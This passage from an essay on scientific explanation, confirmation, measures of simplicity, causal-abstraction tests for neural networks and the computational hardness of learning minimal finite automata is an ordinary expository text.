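Salmon later based explanation on physical processes that carry a mark or a quantity from one place to another. That gives explanations a causal basis, but it doesn't settle which features of a process matter. When a cue strikes a billiard ball, it passes on both momentum and a smudge of blue chalk, but only the momentum explains where the ball goes. Similarly, the pills that John Jones swallows dissolve and enter his bloodstream, but that physical process doesn't explain why he doesn't become pregnant. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock raised this objection in 1995, and Salmon conceded the point two years later.

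Philip Kitcher's unification account (1989) compares whole systems of derivations. An argument pattern is a template with blanks and instructions for filling them. A system is better if it derives more conclusions from fewer patterns, and if its patterns restrict what can go in the blanks. A derivation explains if it belongs to the best system.

A pattern for the solubility of salt already covers hexed salt. Adding a special pattern for hexed salt gives us no new conclusions, and replacing the general pattern with the special one loses every conclusion about unhexed salt. Kitcher treats the flagpole similarly. We can use one pattern to derive the sizes of flagpoles, mountains and stars from their origins and later histories. A second pattern that derives sizes from shadows adds nothing, and it can't replace the first pattern because many objects cast no usable shadow.

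This makes the direction of explanation depend on a count of derivations, which can be equal in both directions. In 1992 Eric Barnes gave the example of the solar system. Using Newton's laws, we can calculate the planets' future positions from their present ones, or their present positions from their future ones. Both calculations use the same kinds of premises and yield equally many conclusions. This is a problem for Kitcher because he wanted to derive our ordinary causal judgments from unification, and we ordinarily think that the present explains the future. Without that aim, he could have accepted that neither direction is privileged in physics.

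**Interventions.** James Woodward's account (2003) starts from what would happen if someone changed things. An intervention on C is a manipulation that can affect the outcome E only by changing C, as in a well-run randomised experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives three requirements for explaining why E has the value e:

- a true generalisation E = f(C) that correctly gives the effect on E of at least some interventions on C;
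- the actual value C = c, from which E = e follows;
- information, from the two together, about how E would differ if C had a different value.

John Jones still wouldn't become pregnant if he stopped taking the pills, and the salt would still dissolve if nobody hexed it, so neither the pills nor the hex meets the first requirement. The flagpole example also gives the right result. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but if someone lengthened the shadow by holding up a board near its tip, the pole would still be 10 metres tall.

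Hempel would have objected that "intervention" is itself a causal notion, so this account can't explain causation to someone who doesn't already accept it. For judging explanations, a more serious problem is that the account seems to reward detail without limit, because its condition removes only factors that make no difference at all. When a mole of gas expands into a larger container, the usual explanation of its final pressure uses volume and temperature. A description of all 6 × 10²³ molecules would let us answer more questions about how things might have gone differently, so on this standard it looks like the better explanation. Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake have raised this objection, and Woodward has replied to it.

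Michael Strevens designed his account of explanation (2008) to remove details that make no difference to whether an event occurs. It begins with a derivation of the event that follows the actual causal influences, as physics describes them. We then remove every premise the derivation doesn't need, and weaken the others if the event still follows. To explain why a window broke, for example, we can replace the rock's exact weight and path with the statement that it was heavy and fast enough. This step removes the spell and the pills. The calculation of the pole's height is excluded from the start because it runs from effect to cause.

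Weakening needs a limit. "Either a rock hit the window or a sonic boom did" is weaker than the statement about the rock, and with suitable details it would still entail that the window broke. Strevens therefore requires the causes that an explanation groups together to be close in their fundamental physics, and rocks and sonic booms are not close in this way.

Critics find this requirement vague and sometimes too strict. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together, and apply to lions and zebras as well as to spiders and flies. These pairs have little in common physically, so by Strevens's standard the equations alone give a shallow explanation. Angela Potochnik objects that scientists who use the equations seem quite satisfied with them. Strevens answers that scientists can take the physical details for granted as a background framework,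 though including them would in principle deepen the explanation.

### Relevance and the question asked

Removing premises can also lead to more than one result, and which premises we can remove depends on exactly what we want to explain. Hempel describes a copper rod that is heated and stretched at the same time. By one law, copper rods lengthen when heated, and by another, they lengthen under stress. If we want to know only why the rod got longer, we can drop either the heating or the stress, but not both. The rule V∧D∧¬U behaved in the same way, except that here the heat and the stress are both real causes. If we ask instead why the rod lengthened by a particular amount, we need both, along with a law for their joint effect.

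In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen made this dependence central to his account. He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which has three parts: the fact to be explained, a set of alternatives to it, and a relation that determines what counts as relevant. Someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped might want to know why this one is warped and another isn't, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. They might want the cause of the warping or the function the shape serves. The context settles which they mean.

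Van Fraassen tells a story in which a shadow explains a tower's height, because someone built the tower that tall so that it would cast a shadow of a certain length. He concludes that the direction of explanation comes from our interests. But Kitcher and Salmon replied in 1987 that the builder's *wish* for such a shadow explains the height. The wish came before the tower, and the shadow itself still does not explain the height.

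Their broader objection is that van Fraassen places almost no limits on the relevance relation. For any two true statements, someone could define a relation that makes one relevant to the other. An astrologer could define "astral influence" and use the positions of the planets to explain when a person died. Van Fraassen can answer that scientific explanations must use relations that current science accepts, which rules out astrology. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true and disagree about whether it explains a phenomenon. Appealing to accepted science gives no guidance in those disputes.

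The choice of question matters, but less than van Fraassen's account requires. Once someone has asked what caused the salt to dissolve, the spell is irrelevant, whatever that person finds interesting.

### Unrelated claims in confirmation theory

A similar problem affects theories of evidence. On a simple and natural view, an observation supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis entails it. Let H be the claim that the lock's rule is V∧D, and suppose that the next visitor has a valid card and an umbrella in daytime. Then H entails E, the observation that the door opens. Let X be the claim that a Norwegian firm made the lock. H∧X also entails E, so on this view the open door supports "the rule is V∧D and a Norwegian firm made the lock". Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction, because X could be any claim.

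Bayesians have a partial answer. They say E supports a claim if learning E makes the claim more probable. Because H entails E, Bayes' theorem reduces to P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E). Suppose P(H) = 0.2, P(E) = 0.5, and P(X) = 0.1, with X independent of H and E.

| Claim | Before the door opens | After | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| X | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| H∧X | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

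The open door makes the conjunction more probable only because it supports H. It does not support the claim about the Norwegian firm. In general, the increase in probability for H∧X equals the increase for H multiplied by P(X | H), so adding an uncertain claim always makes the increase smaller.

How much this achieves depends partly on how we measure support. If we use the difference between the two probabilities, H gains ten times as much as H∧X. Another measure divides the probability of E if the claim is true by the probability of E if the claim is false, which gives 1 / 0.375 ≈ 2.67 for H and 1 / 0.49 ≈ 2.04 for H∧X. But if we use the ratio of the two probabilities, H and H∧X gain equally, since both double. Bayesians who use this ratio therefore can't say that the irrelevant addition weakens the support.

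The calculation also doesn't distinguish relevant claims from irrelevant ones. X could instead be a claim about how the lock works, for instance that it checks each card against a list at the reception desk. If this claim also has probability 0.1 given H, the probability of the conjunction again rises from 0.02 to 0.04. Adding a claim to H lowers the probability because the claim is improbable, so a useful detail about the mechanism lowers it as much as an equally improbable but useless one about Norway.

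Choosing hypotheses by probability alone won't always remove irrelevant structure. The coat rule (V∧D∧R)∨(V∧D∧¬R) is logically equivalent to V∧D, so the two must have the same probability. In the hexed salt example, the irrelevant condition can even raise the probability. "All hexed table salt dissolves" follows from "all table salt dissolves", so it can't be less probable, and it will be more probable if there is any chance that only the hexed salt dissolves. Adding a claim to a hypothesis makes it stronger and riskier, but the spell is a condition inside the law, so it makes the law weaker and safer.

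### Explanations of neural networks

Researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks have adopted a specification based on interventions. They propose an algorithm that a network might be using, and a map from the network's internal states to the algorithm's intermediate results. If the network and the algorithm respond to interventions in matching ways under this map, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

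In a common test, researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and let it finish. They then make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the outputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials in which the outputs agree. This test is stricter than the deductive-nomological model because it checks the effect of changing the intermediate steps.

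Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial if the map can be any reversible function of each layer's state. Given five assumptions, any algorithm for the network's task matches the network perfectly under some such map.

The door example shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose a network follows V∧D and its middle layer retains all four facts about each visitor. One algorithm checks the card and then the time. Another follows the coat rule, checking separately for authorised daytime visitors with and without a red coat. Every visitor puts the middle layer in a different state, so a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table, assigning each state the results the coat algorithm would have reached. When a test swaps in a result from another visitor, the map can select a state that leads to the required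 output. The network then passes the test for the coat algorithm even if the coat never affects its decision.

The assumptions are less demanding than one might expect:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the algorithm's steps.
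- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that, before training, the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers, the usual architecture of language models. But their proof treats weights and activations as exact real numbers, and rounding on an actual computer could make two states identical. The third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice. The last assumption, that the network and the algorithm already produce the same outputs, limits the result more than the slogan "any network, any algorithm" suggests. The theorem doesn't show, for example, that a network that sorts numbers is playing chess.

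The experiments go further by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a language model reads a sentence that introduces two people and says that one gives something to the other, and it has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm determines whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. With a complicated non-linear map, however, the algorithm matched models of all sizes, and it perfectly matched untrained, randomly initialised models.

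An untrained model that can't do the task is not solving it with this algorithm. The map was itself a trained neural network with up to eight layers, so it could supply structure that the model lacked.

A smaller network gave similar results. It had to decide whether two pairs of inputs had the same relation, with both pairs equal or both unequal. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the network's state, the proposed intermediate results were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. Researchers could take this as evidence of where the network performs the computation. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complicated map reached over 80% accuracy on the first layer even before the network was trained.

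No type of map worked well for one algorithm, which began by copying the first input. Its accuracy stayed near 50%. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for this algorithm, because the network seemed to retain the information. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so researchers may still fail to find one.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues (2025) had already shown that many algorithms can match the same network. More than one of these algorithms may be right. For example, an algorithm that compares both pairs of inputs and then compares the results is a more detailed version of one that first compares only the left pair, and a network could fit both descriptions. Algorithms that describe incompatible steps are a problem, because the test gives no reason to prefer one of them.

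One reply is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. The theorem then no longer applies, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. If a network stores information nonlinearly, the test could reject an accurate explanation of it.

Another reply is that the matching maps merely overfit. Sutter and colleagues agree that the map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, since it requires complete information about the network and its states. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs, so it is sensible to add success on new inputs to the test. But they measured accuracy on held-out examples in their experiments, and some maps still matched untrained models, so this requirement alone didn't rule out those matches. A test on inputs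 that differ more from the training examples might be stricter.

A third possibility is to ask how complicated a map must be to work. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Maps with one or two layers succeeded only later, and linear maps came close only once training was complete. So the simplest map that worked became simpler as the model learned the task. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. Researchers had the same dispute about probes, which are classifiers that read information from a network's internal state. Some proposed limiting how much a probe could memorise, and others proposed measuring how many bits its description needed, but they never settled on a rule.

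## What counts as simple

The dispute about maps and probes is partly about how to measure simplicity. A map with few layers can still need a long description, and rules, equations and scientific theories can also be simple by one measure but not by another. The table lists the most common measures, which can rank the same hypotheses in different orders. Some apply only to a whole class of hypotheses.

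| Measure | What it counts | What it applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literals | attributes and negated attributes in a formula | one written rule |
| States | conditions a machine can be in as it reads a case | one machine |
| Adjustable parameters | numbers left open until someone fits the data | a family of equations |
| Capacity | cases that the class can label in every possible way | a class of hypotheses |
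| Kinds of entity | sorts of thing that must exist if the theory is true | one theory |
| Description length | bits needed to write the hypothesis in a fixed language | one hypothesis |

### Literals and states

The number of literals in a rule depends on how we write it. V∧D has two and the coat rule (V∧D∧R)∨(V∧D∧¬R) has six, although both open the door in the same four cases. We can avoid this by counting the literals in the shortest formula with the same extension, which gives two for both rules.

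The count still depends on which connectives the formulas can use. Another lock opens when an even number of the four facts are true. Eight of the 16 cases qualify, and any two of them differ in at least two facts, so any conjunction that covers two of them also covers a case where the lock should stay shut. A formula made of conjunctions joined by "or" therefore needs eight conjunctions of four literals each, 32 in total. If the language also has a symbol for "exactly one of these two", four literals are enough.

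Simplicity can also be measured by how many states a machine needs if it reads the four facts one at a time. A machine for the even-number lock needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". The natural machine for V∧D has four (nothing read, card valid, both conditions met, a condition failed), and two would be too few. V∧D is therefore more complicated than the even-number rule by states, though it is much simpler by literals when only "and", "or" and "not" are available.

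### Parameters and capacity

Scientists who fit curves to data usually measure simplicity by counting adjustable parameters. The family of straight lines y = a + bx has two, and the family of parabolas y = a + bx + cx² has three. A particular curve has none, because its numbers are already chosen, so the count can't rank two curves from the same family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Gregor Mendel's peas. Across seven traits, dominant forms outnumbered recessive ones by 2.98 to 1 on average, and Mendel proposed that the true ratio was 3 to 1. Most people would call 3 simpler than 2.98, but both ratios have zero adjustable parameters.

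Confusing families with their members can also lead to contradictions. The physicist Harold Jeffreys proposed that simpler laws are more probable before any evidence, which would make "the true curve is a line" more probable than "the true curve is a parabola". Karl Popper objected that every line is a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², with c = 0, so the second claim is true whenever the first is and can't be less probable. Requiring c ≠ 0 for parabolas can rescue Jeffreys's proposal, because the two families then no longer overlap.

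The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how many patterns a class of hypotheses can fit. Learning theorists measure this with the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of cases if, for every way of labelling those cases, some hypothesis in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest. Some guarantees about performance on unseen cases depend on it.

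For the door, the class of all classifiers shatters all 16 cases, so its VC dimension is 16. The conjunctions have a VC dimension of 4, because they shatter the four cases 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 but no set of five. Each of the four cases lacks a different fact, so a conjunction can exclude any combination of them by requiring the facts they lack. V∧D belongs to both classes but has no VC dimension of its own, because VC dimension is a property of a class.

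Two one-parameter families of rules can have very different VC dimensions. Suppose a lock responds to a single measurement x. The rules "open if x is greater than t" have a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of t opens the lock for a smaller measurement and keeps it shut for a larger one. The rules "open if sin(ωx) is positive" also have one parameter, ω, but their VC dimension is infinite.

To see why, take the measurements 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose the correct answers are shut, open and shut. Let ω = 1011π. Then ωx is 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. The sine is negative just above an odd multiple of π and positive just above an even one, so the rule gives shut, open and shut. Read from the right, the digits of 1011 start with a fixed 1, followed by a 1 for each "shut" and a 0 for each "open", in the order of the measurements. The same method works for any labels and any number of measurements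 of this form.

This sine rule is a memorised list stored in the digits of a single number, ω. However many digits ω has, it counts as one parameter, but each digit adds to the description length.

### Kinds of entity

Philosophers often apply Occam's razor to what a theory claims to exist. They call this kind of simplicity *parsimony*, and the simplicity of a theory's statements *elegance*. The two often conflict. For example, astronomers explained why other planets strayed from their predicted orbits by postulating an unseen planet, Neptune, which added an entity but left the laws of motion as simple as before.

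A theory's entities can be hard to count. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton compares a theory that treats a gas as a continuous fluid with one that treats it as about 10²⁴ molecules. The fluid theory has far fewer entities if the fluid counts as one thing, but infinitely many more if each part counts separately.

Most philosophers count kinds instead of individuals, which makes the 10²⁴ molecules much less of a problem. But the count then depends on how they divide the world into kinds. It isn't clear, for example, whether a new particle made from known particles is a new kind of thing. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of the theory that all our ultimate desires are selfish. It needs fewer types of ultimate desire than its rival, but it has to assume that people have more beliefs about what will benefit them.

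### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s how much a measure of simplicity can depend on vocabulary. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a future time t, such as the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. *Bleen* is the same with the colours swapped.

Suppose that every emerald gemologists have examined so far is green. Since they examined them all before 2030, the emeralds are all also grue, so the records fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The hypotheses differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before 2030, which are green under the first and blue under the second. Neither hypothesis requires any stone to change colour.

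An obvious reply is that "grue" is a more complicated term because its definition mentions a date. But imagine people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. They would have to define our terms like this:

- *green*: examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen;
- *blue*: examined before t and bleen, or not examined before t and grue.

In the grue speakers' language, "green" is the term with a date in its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out that this language and English are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or definitions shows which terms to use for predictions. If we measure simplicity by the length of a hypothesis in each language's basic terms, English speakers and grue speakers will get opposite rankings.

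Goodman's own answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so "green" is better entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one with better-entrenched terms.

This describes what people do, but it doesn't show that their predictions are likely to be true. A community that had always used "grue" would be just as entitled to predict blue emeralds. Goodman thought it was a mistake to demand a deeper justification. In his view, we justify rules of inference, including those of deductive logic, by adjusting the rules and our particular judgments until they agree. Howard Kahane's *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) uses counterexamples to argue that entrenchment fails even as a solution to Goodman's own riddle.

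Others have looked for a standard of simplicity outside language. David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more *natural* than others, and that those of fundamental physics, such as mass, are the most natural. He needed this idea to define laws of nature. As Sider explains, Lewis took laws to be the regularities that follow from the system of statements with the best balance of simplicity and information. He measured simplicity in a language whose basic terms all name perfectly natural properties. Without this restriction, someone could invent a predicate F that applies to things only if the world is exactly as it is, and then describe everything with "all things are F".

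*Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors* (Bradley 2020) applies naturalness to induction. Suppose two emeralds are each either green or blue, and the first turns out to be green. If the four combinations of colours were equally probable at the start, the chance that the second is green is still 1/2, so we have learned nothing about it. If we instead give probability 1/3 to each combination in which the colours match and 1/6 to each of the others, the chance rises to 2/3. But suppose someone examines the first emerald before t and nobody examines the second until after t. A grue speaker who favours matching stones in the same way will give the higher probabilities to the combinations that we call mismatched. For that speaker, the chance that the second emerald is green falls to 1/3. Bradley proposes that we favour uniformity in natural properties.

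Green is not a fundamental property. Pruss (2021), in *Naturalness and induction*, notes that, roughly, a green object emits or reflects light with a strong enough peak around 540 nanometres. But a red LED can look white when it is off, so a proper definition must combine emitted and reflected light under some standard conditions. A defender of naturalness can reply that it comes in degrees, and that the definition of "grue" needs all of this plus a date. That makes green more natural than grue, but only if we measure naturalness by the length of a definition in the language of physics. We then need a reason to think that physics provides the right language for predicting the colours of stones. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* raises the related concern that one division of properties may not serve both metaphysics and induction.

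Bradley acknowledges that the proposal compares hypotheses only when they share the same fundamental properties, so we can't use it to choose between a Newtonian world and a quantum one.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Computer scientists have a general definition of description length, called *Kolmogorov complexity*. For a programming language L that can express any computation, the Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis h, written K_L(h), is the length in bits of the shortest program in L that produces h. It is named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, one of several people who developed the idea in the 1960s.

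The definition includes a language, so the grue problem could easily return. The *invariance theorem* limits it. For any two such languages L and M, there is a constant c such that, for every hypothesis h,

|K_L(h) − K_M(h)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for M written in L, meaning an L program that runs programs written in M. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest M program for h gives an L program for h, so the shortest L program is longer than the shortest M program by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer interpreter, so it depends on the two languages but not on h.

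For example, suppose that V∧D takes 20 bits in L and D∧¬U takes 21, because of the negation. Now define M so that the single bit 1 is a complete program that produces D∧¬U, and a 0 followed by any L program does what that program does in L.

| Hypothesis | Bits in L | Bits in M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V∧D | 20 | 21 |
| D∧¬U | 21 | 1 |
| A hypothesis with a million-bit description | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 |

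The length of a hypothesis differs by at most 20 bits between the two languages, so c = 20. That is only 0.002% of the length of the million-bit hypothesis, and the percentage is even smaller for longer ones. But 20 bits is enough to reverse the ranking of the two door rules.

The theorem guarantees that two hypotheses keep their order only if their lengths differ by more than 2c, which here is 40 bits, since one could grow by c while the other shrinks by c. For ordinary programming languages, an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits. If c were 5,000, the guarantee would cover only differences of more than 10,000 bits. A complete list of the door's answers takes 16 bits plus a short instruction for reading it, so no two rules for the door would differ enough in length for the guarantee to apply.

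*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) proves more generally that, for any finite set of hypotheses, we can choose a language that ranks them in any order we like. More evidence helps because a record that contradicts a hypothesis eliminates it, however short its description. But after any finite number of records, we can still reorder any finite set of surviving hypotheses by changing the language again.

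M could be called rigged, since its designer built D∧¬U into it. We could try to correct for this by adding the length of a language's definition to the length of every description in it, but the definition must also be written in some language. Muhlstein points out that whichever language we start from will come out as the simplest, because every other language then needs an interpreter.

Still, a notion of simplicity that doesn't depend on language has some support. If one hypothesis is much shorter than another in many languages that people designed for other purposes, notation is unlikely to explain the difference. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the people who designed those languages all had similar senses and interests.

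The VC dimension doesn't depend on notation, because it depends only on the hypotheses' extensions. But someone still has to choose the class. Suppose we replace the fact V with X, which is true when a visitor has exactly one of a valid card and an umbrella. The facts X, D, U and R identify the same 16 cases, and conjunctions of them also have a VC dimension of 4. But these conjunctions no longer include the intended rule, V∧D, because "valid card" has become "exactly one of X and U".

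### Background facts and the questions people ask

Norton concludes that no universal principle of simplicity can guide us to the truth. When an appeal to simplicity works, he argues, it is shorthand for facts that people already know about the subject. For example, someone who sees a single line of alternating left and right footprints on a beach will infer that one bird made them, which seems simpler than two one-legged birds hopping in step. But if the beach is covered with tracks, most people will infer that there were many birds, even though a single bird would be simpler by the same count. People make both judgments because they know that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common.

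Norton makes the same argument about curves. He simulated data from the line y = x, with very little noise and x between 0 and 0.9. Then he replaced x with z = arcsin x, which turns the line into y = sin z. No polynomial matches this curve exactly. Linear, quadratic, cubic and quartic curves in z all fitted the data well, but they failed as soon as he extended them beyond the range of the data. Someone who tried polynomials in order of simplicity would have found the right curve using x but never using z, although both variables contain the same information.

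In practice, scientists choose the curves to suit the subject. When nineteenth-century astronomers found a new comet, they tried a parabola first, then an ellipse, then a hyperbola. They tried these three curves because gravitation theory predicts them, and started with the parabola because most comets they could see had nearly parabolic orbits. Counting parameters also favors a parabola over an ellipse, which has one more, but it doesn't explain why they ignored straight lines, which are simpler still.

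These examples are convincing, but people learned that flocks are common from earlier observations, which also fit many other hypotheses, including some about how birds behave when nobody is watching. If background facts settle every choice between hypotheses, we need to explain how people established those facts without relying on simplicity.

Harman, Ranney and colleagues (1988), in *A Theory of Simplicity*, relate simplicity to the person who uses the hypothesis. They imagine someone measuring how pressure P affects a ceramic's conductivity. The results are 2, 6, 8 and 18 at pressures of 1, 3, 4 and 9. Both of these hypotheses fit:

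- F(P) = 2P
- F(P) = 2P + (P−1)(P−3)(P−4)(P−9)

The added product is zero at all four measured pressures, but at P = 7 the hypotheses predict 14 and −130. The second formula looks longer, but we could invent an operator $ and write it as F(P) = 2$P, or even use a single symbol for the whole hypothesis. Harman and colleagues therefore count the steps a person needs to get from the hypothesis to the data. Inventing a symbol doesn't reduce the number of steps, because the person still has to expand it and do the multiplication. On this measure, a hypothesis can also become simpler for someone who learns the multiplication table.

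Counting steps doesn't solve Goodman's riddle on its own, because "all emeralds are grue" leads directly to the observation that an emerald is grue. Harman and colleagues add that the steps should lead to answers the person wants. People want to know whether stones are green or blue, so the green hypothesis is simpler *for them*.

Wanting to know a stone's colour is different from wanting it to be green, so this isn't necessarily wishful thinking. A more serious problem is that someone who cared about which stones were grue would have the same reason to predict blue ones. Harman and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether believing a hypothesis because it is easier to use is wishful thinking.

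## Finding the simplest hypothesis that fits

Once people agree on a measure of simplicity, they still have to find the simplest hypothesis that fits the records. Checking one hypothesis is usually quick, but there may be an enormous number of candidates. Computer scientists have studied this search most closely for finite automata, machines whose size is their number of states.

### A machine for seven strings

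Suppose a device accepts or rejects strings of the letters a and b, and a log contains seven labelled examples:

- accepted: the empty string, b, aa and aba;
- rejected: a, ab and ba.

A *finite automaton* begins in a start state. Each time it reads a letter, the current state and that letter determine its next state, which may be the same one. It accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state.

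A machine can fit the log by memorising it, with a separate state for every beginning (or *prefix*) of a recorded string. Here every prefix is itself in the log, so this machine has seven states. They form a tree with six arrows, such as the arrow for b from "a" to "ab". A complete machine needs an arrow for each letter from each state, or 14 in total, so eight are missing and the tree gives no answer for a string like bb. Each missing arrow could point to any of the seven states, so there are 7⁸ = 5,764,801 ways to complete the machine, and all of them fit the log.

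A one-state machine can't fit, because it gives every string the same answer. There are 64 two-state machines, since each of the four arrows can point to either state and each state can accept or reject. The log rules out all but one:

- The device accepts the empty string and rejects a, so the start state accepts, and a leads from it to a second state that rejects.
- It accepts b, so b leads from the start state back to itself.
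- It accepts aa, so a leads from the second state to the start.
- It rejects ab, so b leads from the second state back to itself.

The resulting machine accepts a string exactly when the number of a's is even. Five of the seven records were enough to determine it, and it also gives the right answers for the other two, ba and aba.

### Merging states

Listing all the machines of each size soon becomes impractical. A common alternative is *state merging*, which *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes as a way to shrink the memorising machine. The learner picks two states and treats them as one. If both have an arrow for the same letter, the states at the ends of those arrows must also merge, because a letter can lead from a state to only one next state. If this would combine an accepting state with a rejecting one, the learner abandons the merge.

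For the seven strings, a learner that considers the shortest prefixes first would proceed like this:

| Prefix considered | Result | States left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | conflicts with the start state, so it stays separate | 7 |
| b | merges with the start, which forces ba to merge with a | 5 |
| aa | merges with the start | 4 |
| ab | conflicts with the start but merges with a, which forces aba to merge with aa | 2 |

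This produces the even-number machine. Merging also generalises from the log. Once b has merged with the start state, the machine accepts bb and every longer string of b's, although the log contains only b.

A merge that causes no conflict can still be a mistake. Suppose another log shows that the device accepts the empty string and aa, and rejects a, aba and bab. A two-state machine that accepts strings of even length fits all five records. But the same procedure starts by merging b with the start state, because nothing in this log forbids it. The strings ab and bab then lead to the same state, which must reject because the device rejects bab. This state can't merge with the start state, which accepts. It can't merge with the state for a either, because the device accepts aa but rejects aba, so adding another a must give different results from the two states. The procedure therefore ends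 with three states, one more than necessary.

The procedure in these examples is called RPNI. A refinement called EDSM scores the possible merges and chooses the one with the most evidence for it. In von Berg and Aichernig's version, a merge scores higher the more states it unites. This doesn't help with the second log, because merging b with the start unites three pairs of states and no other permitted merge unites more than two.

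Both methods are still useful. *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (2016) reports that RPNI often produces small automata in practice, and *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) calls EDSM the state of the art for learning automata from a fixed set of examples. Such methods are also certain to recover the smallest machine if the log contains the right strings, but which strings are right depends on the machine, which the learner doesn't know beforehand.

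### Why no fast method can promise the smallest machine

In 1978 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of examples is *NP-hard*. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would give fast methods for thousands of other problems, for which decades of work have produced none. Here "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast method, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

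Gold's proof needed an amendment for the machines described here. Lingg, de Oliveira Oliveira and Wolf (2022), in *Learning from Positive and Negative Examples*, point out that his automata have their outputs on the arrows between states rather than on the states themselves, which can make them smaller. Such a machine needs only one state to recognise strings of 0s and 1s that end in 0, whereas an ordinary automaton needs two. Lingg and colleagues found counterexamples to two published adaptations of the proof, including one in a textbook, and gave a correct proof for ordinary automata with a two-letter alphabet.

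A later proof, which Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara (2026), in *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String*, attribute to Zhang, shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with another NP-hard problem, colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that linked points always differ. It turns the network into a log, with one letter for each point and one for each link:

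- The device accepts the empty string and rejects each point's letter on its own.
- For each link, it accepts one of the two points followed by the link's letter, and rejects the other point followed by the same letter.

After reading a point's letter, the machine is in a rejecting state, which we can treat as that point's colour. Linked points can't share a state, because the same link letter, read next, must lead to acceptance for one and rejection for the other. A machine with K rejecting states and one accepting state can therefore fit the log if and only if K colours are enough for the network. A fast way to find the smallest machine would also quickly find a colouring with the fewest colours.

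Dumitru and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard even if the log consists of all the prefixes of a single string over a two-letter alphabet. Recording a device's answer after every step of one long run produces such a log.

Even finding a machine close to the smallest is hard. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, proved that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a consistent machine with fewer than optᵏ states, where *opt* is the number of states in the smallest one and k is any fixed number. This rules out even a guarantee of fewer than opt³ states, which would allow almost a million where 100 are enough. *Pre-Reduction Graph Products* (2014) strengthened the result by showing that it is NP-hard to guarantee a machine within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, where n is the size of the log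 and ε is any number above zero. The memorising machine is always within a factor of roughly n, so no fast method can guarantee a much better result than memorising.

By contrast, shrinking a machine without changing any of its answers is easy. Pitt and Warmuth consider someone who builds a machine that accepts only the recorded acceptances and then shrinks it. For the first log above, the smallest machine that accepts only the empty string, b, aa and aba has five states, including one for strings that can no longer succeed, and it is still a memorised list. To reach the two-state machine, the learner has to change the answers for strings outside the log, and it is hard to choose which ones.

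These results describe the worst case. If the log contains every string up to some length, a fast method can find the smallest machine, though Pitt and Warmuth note that the problem becomes NP-hard again when even a small fraction of those strings is missing. Good software can still solve moderately large problems.

### The shortest temporal formula

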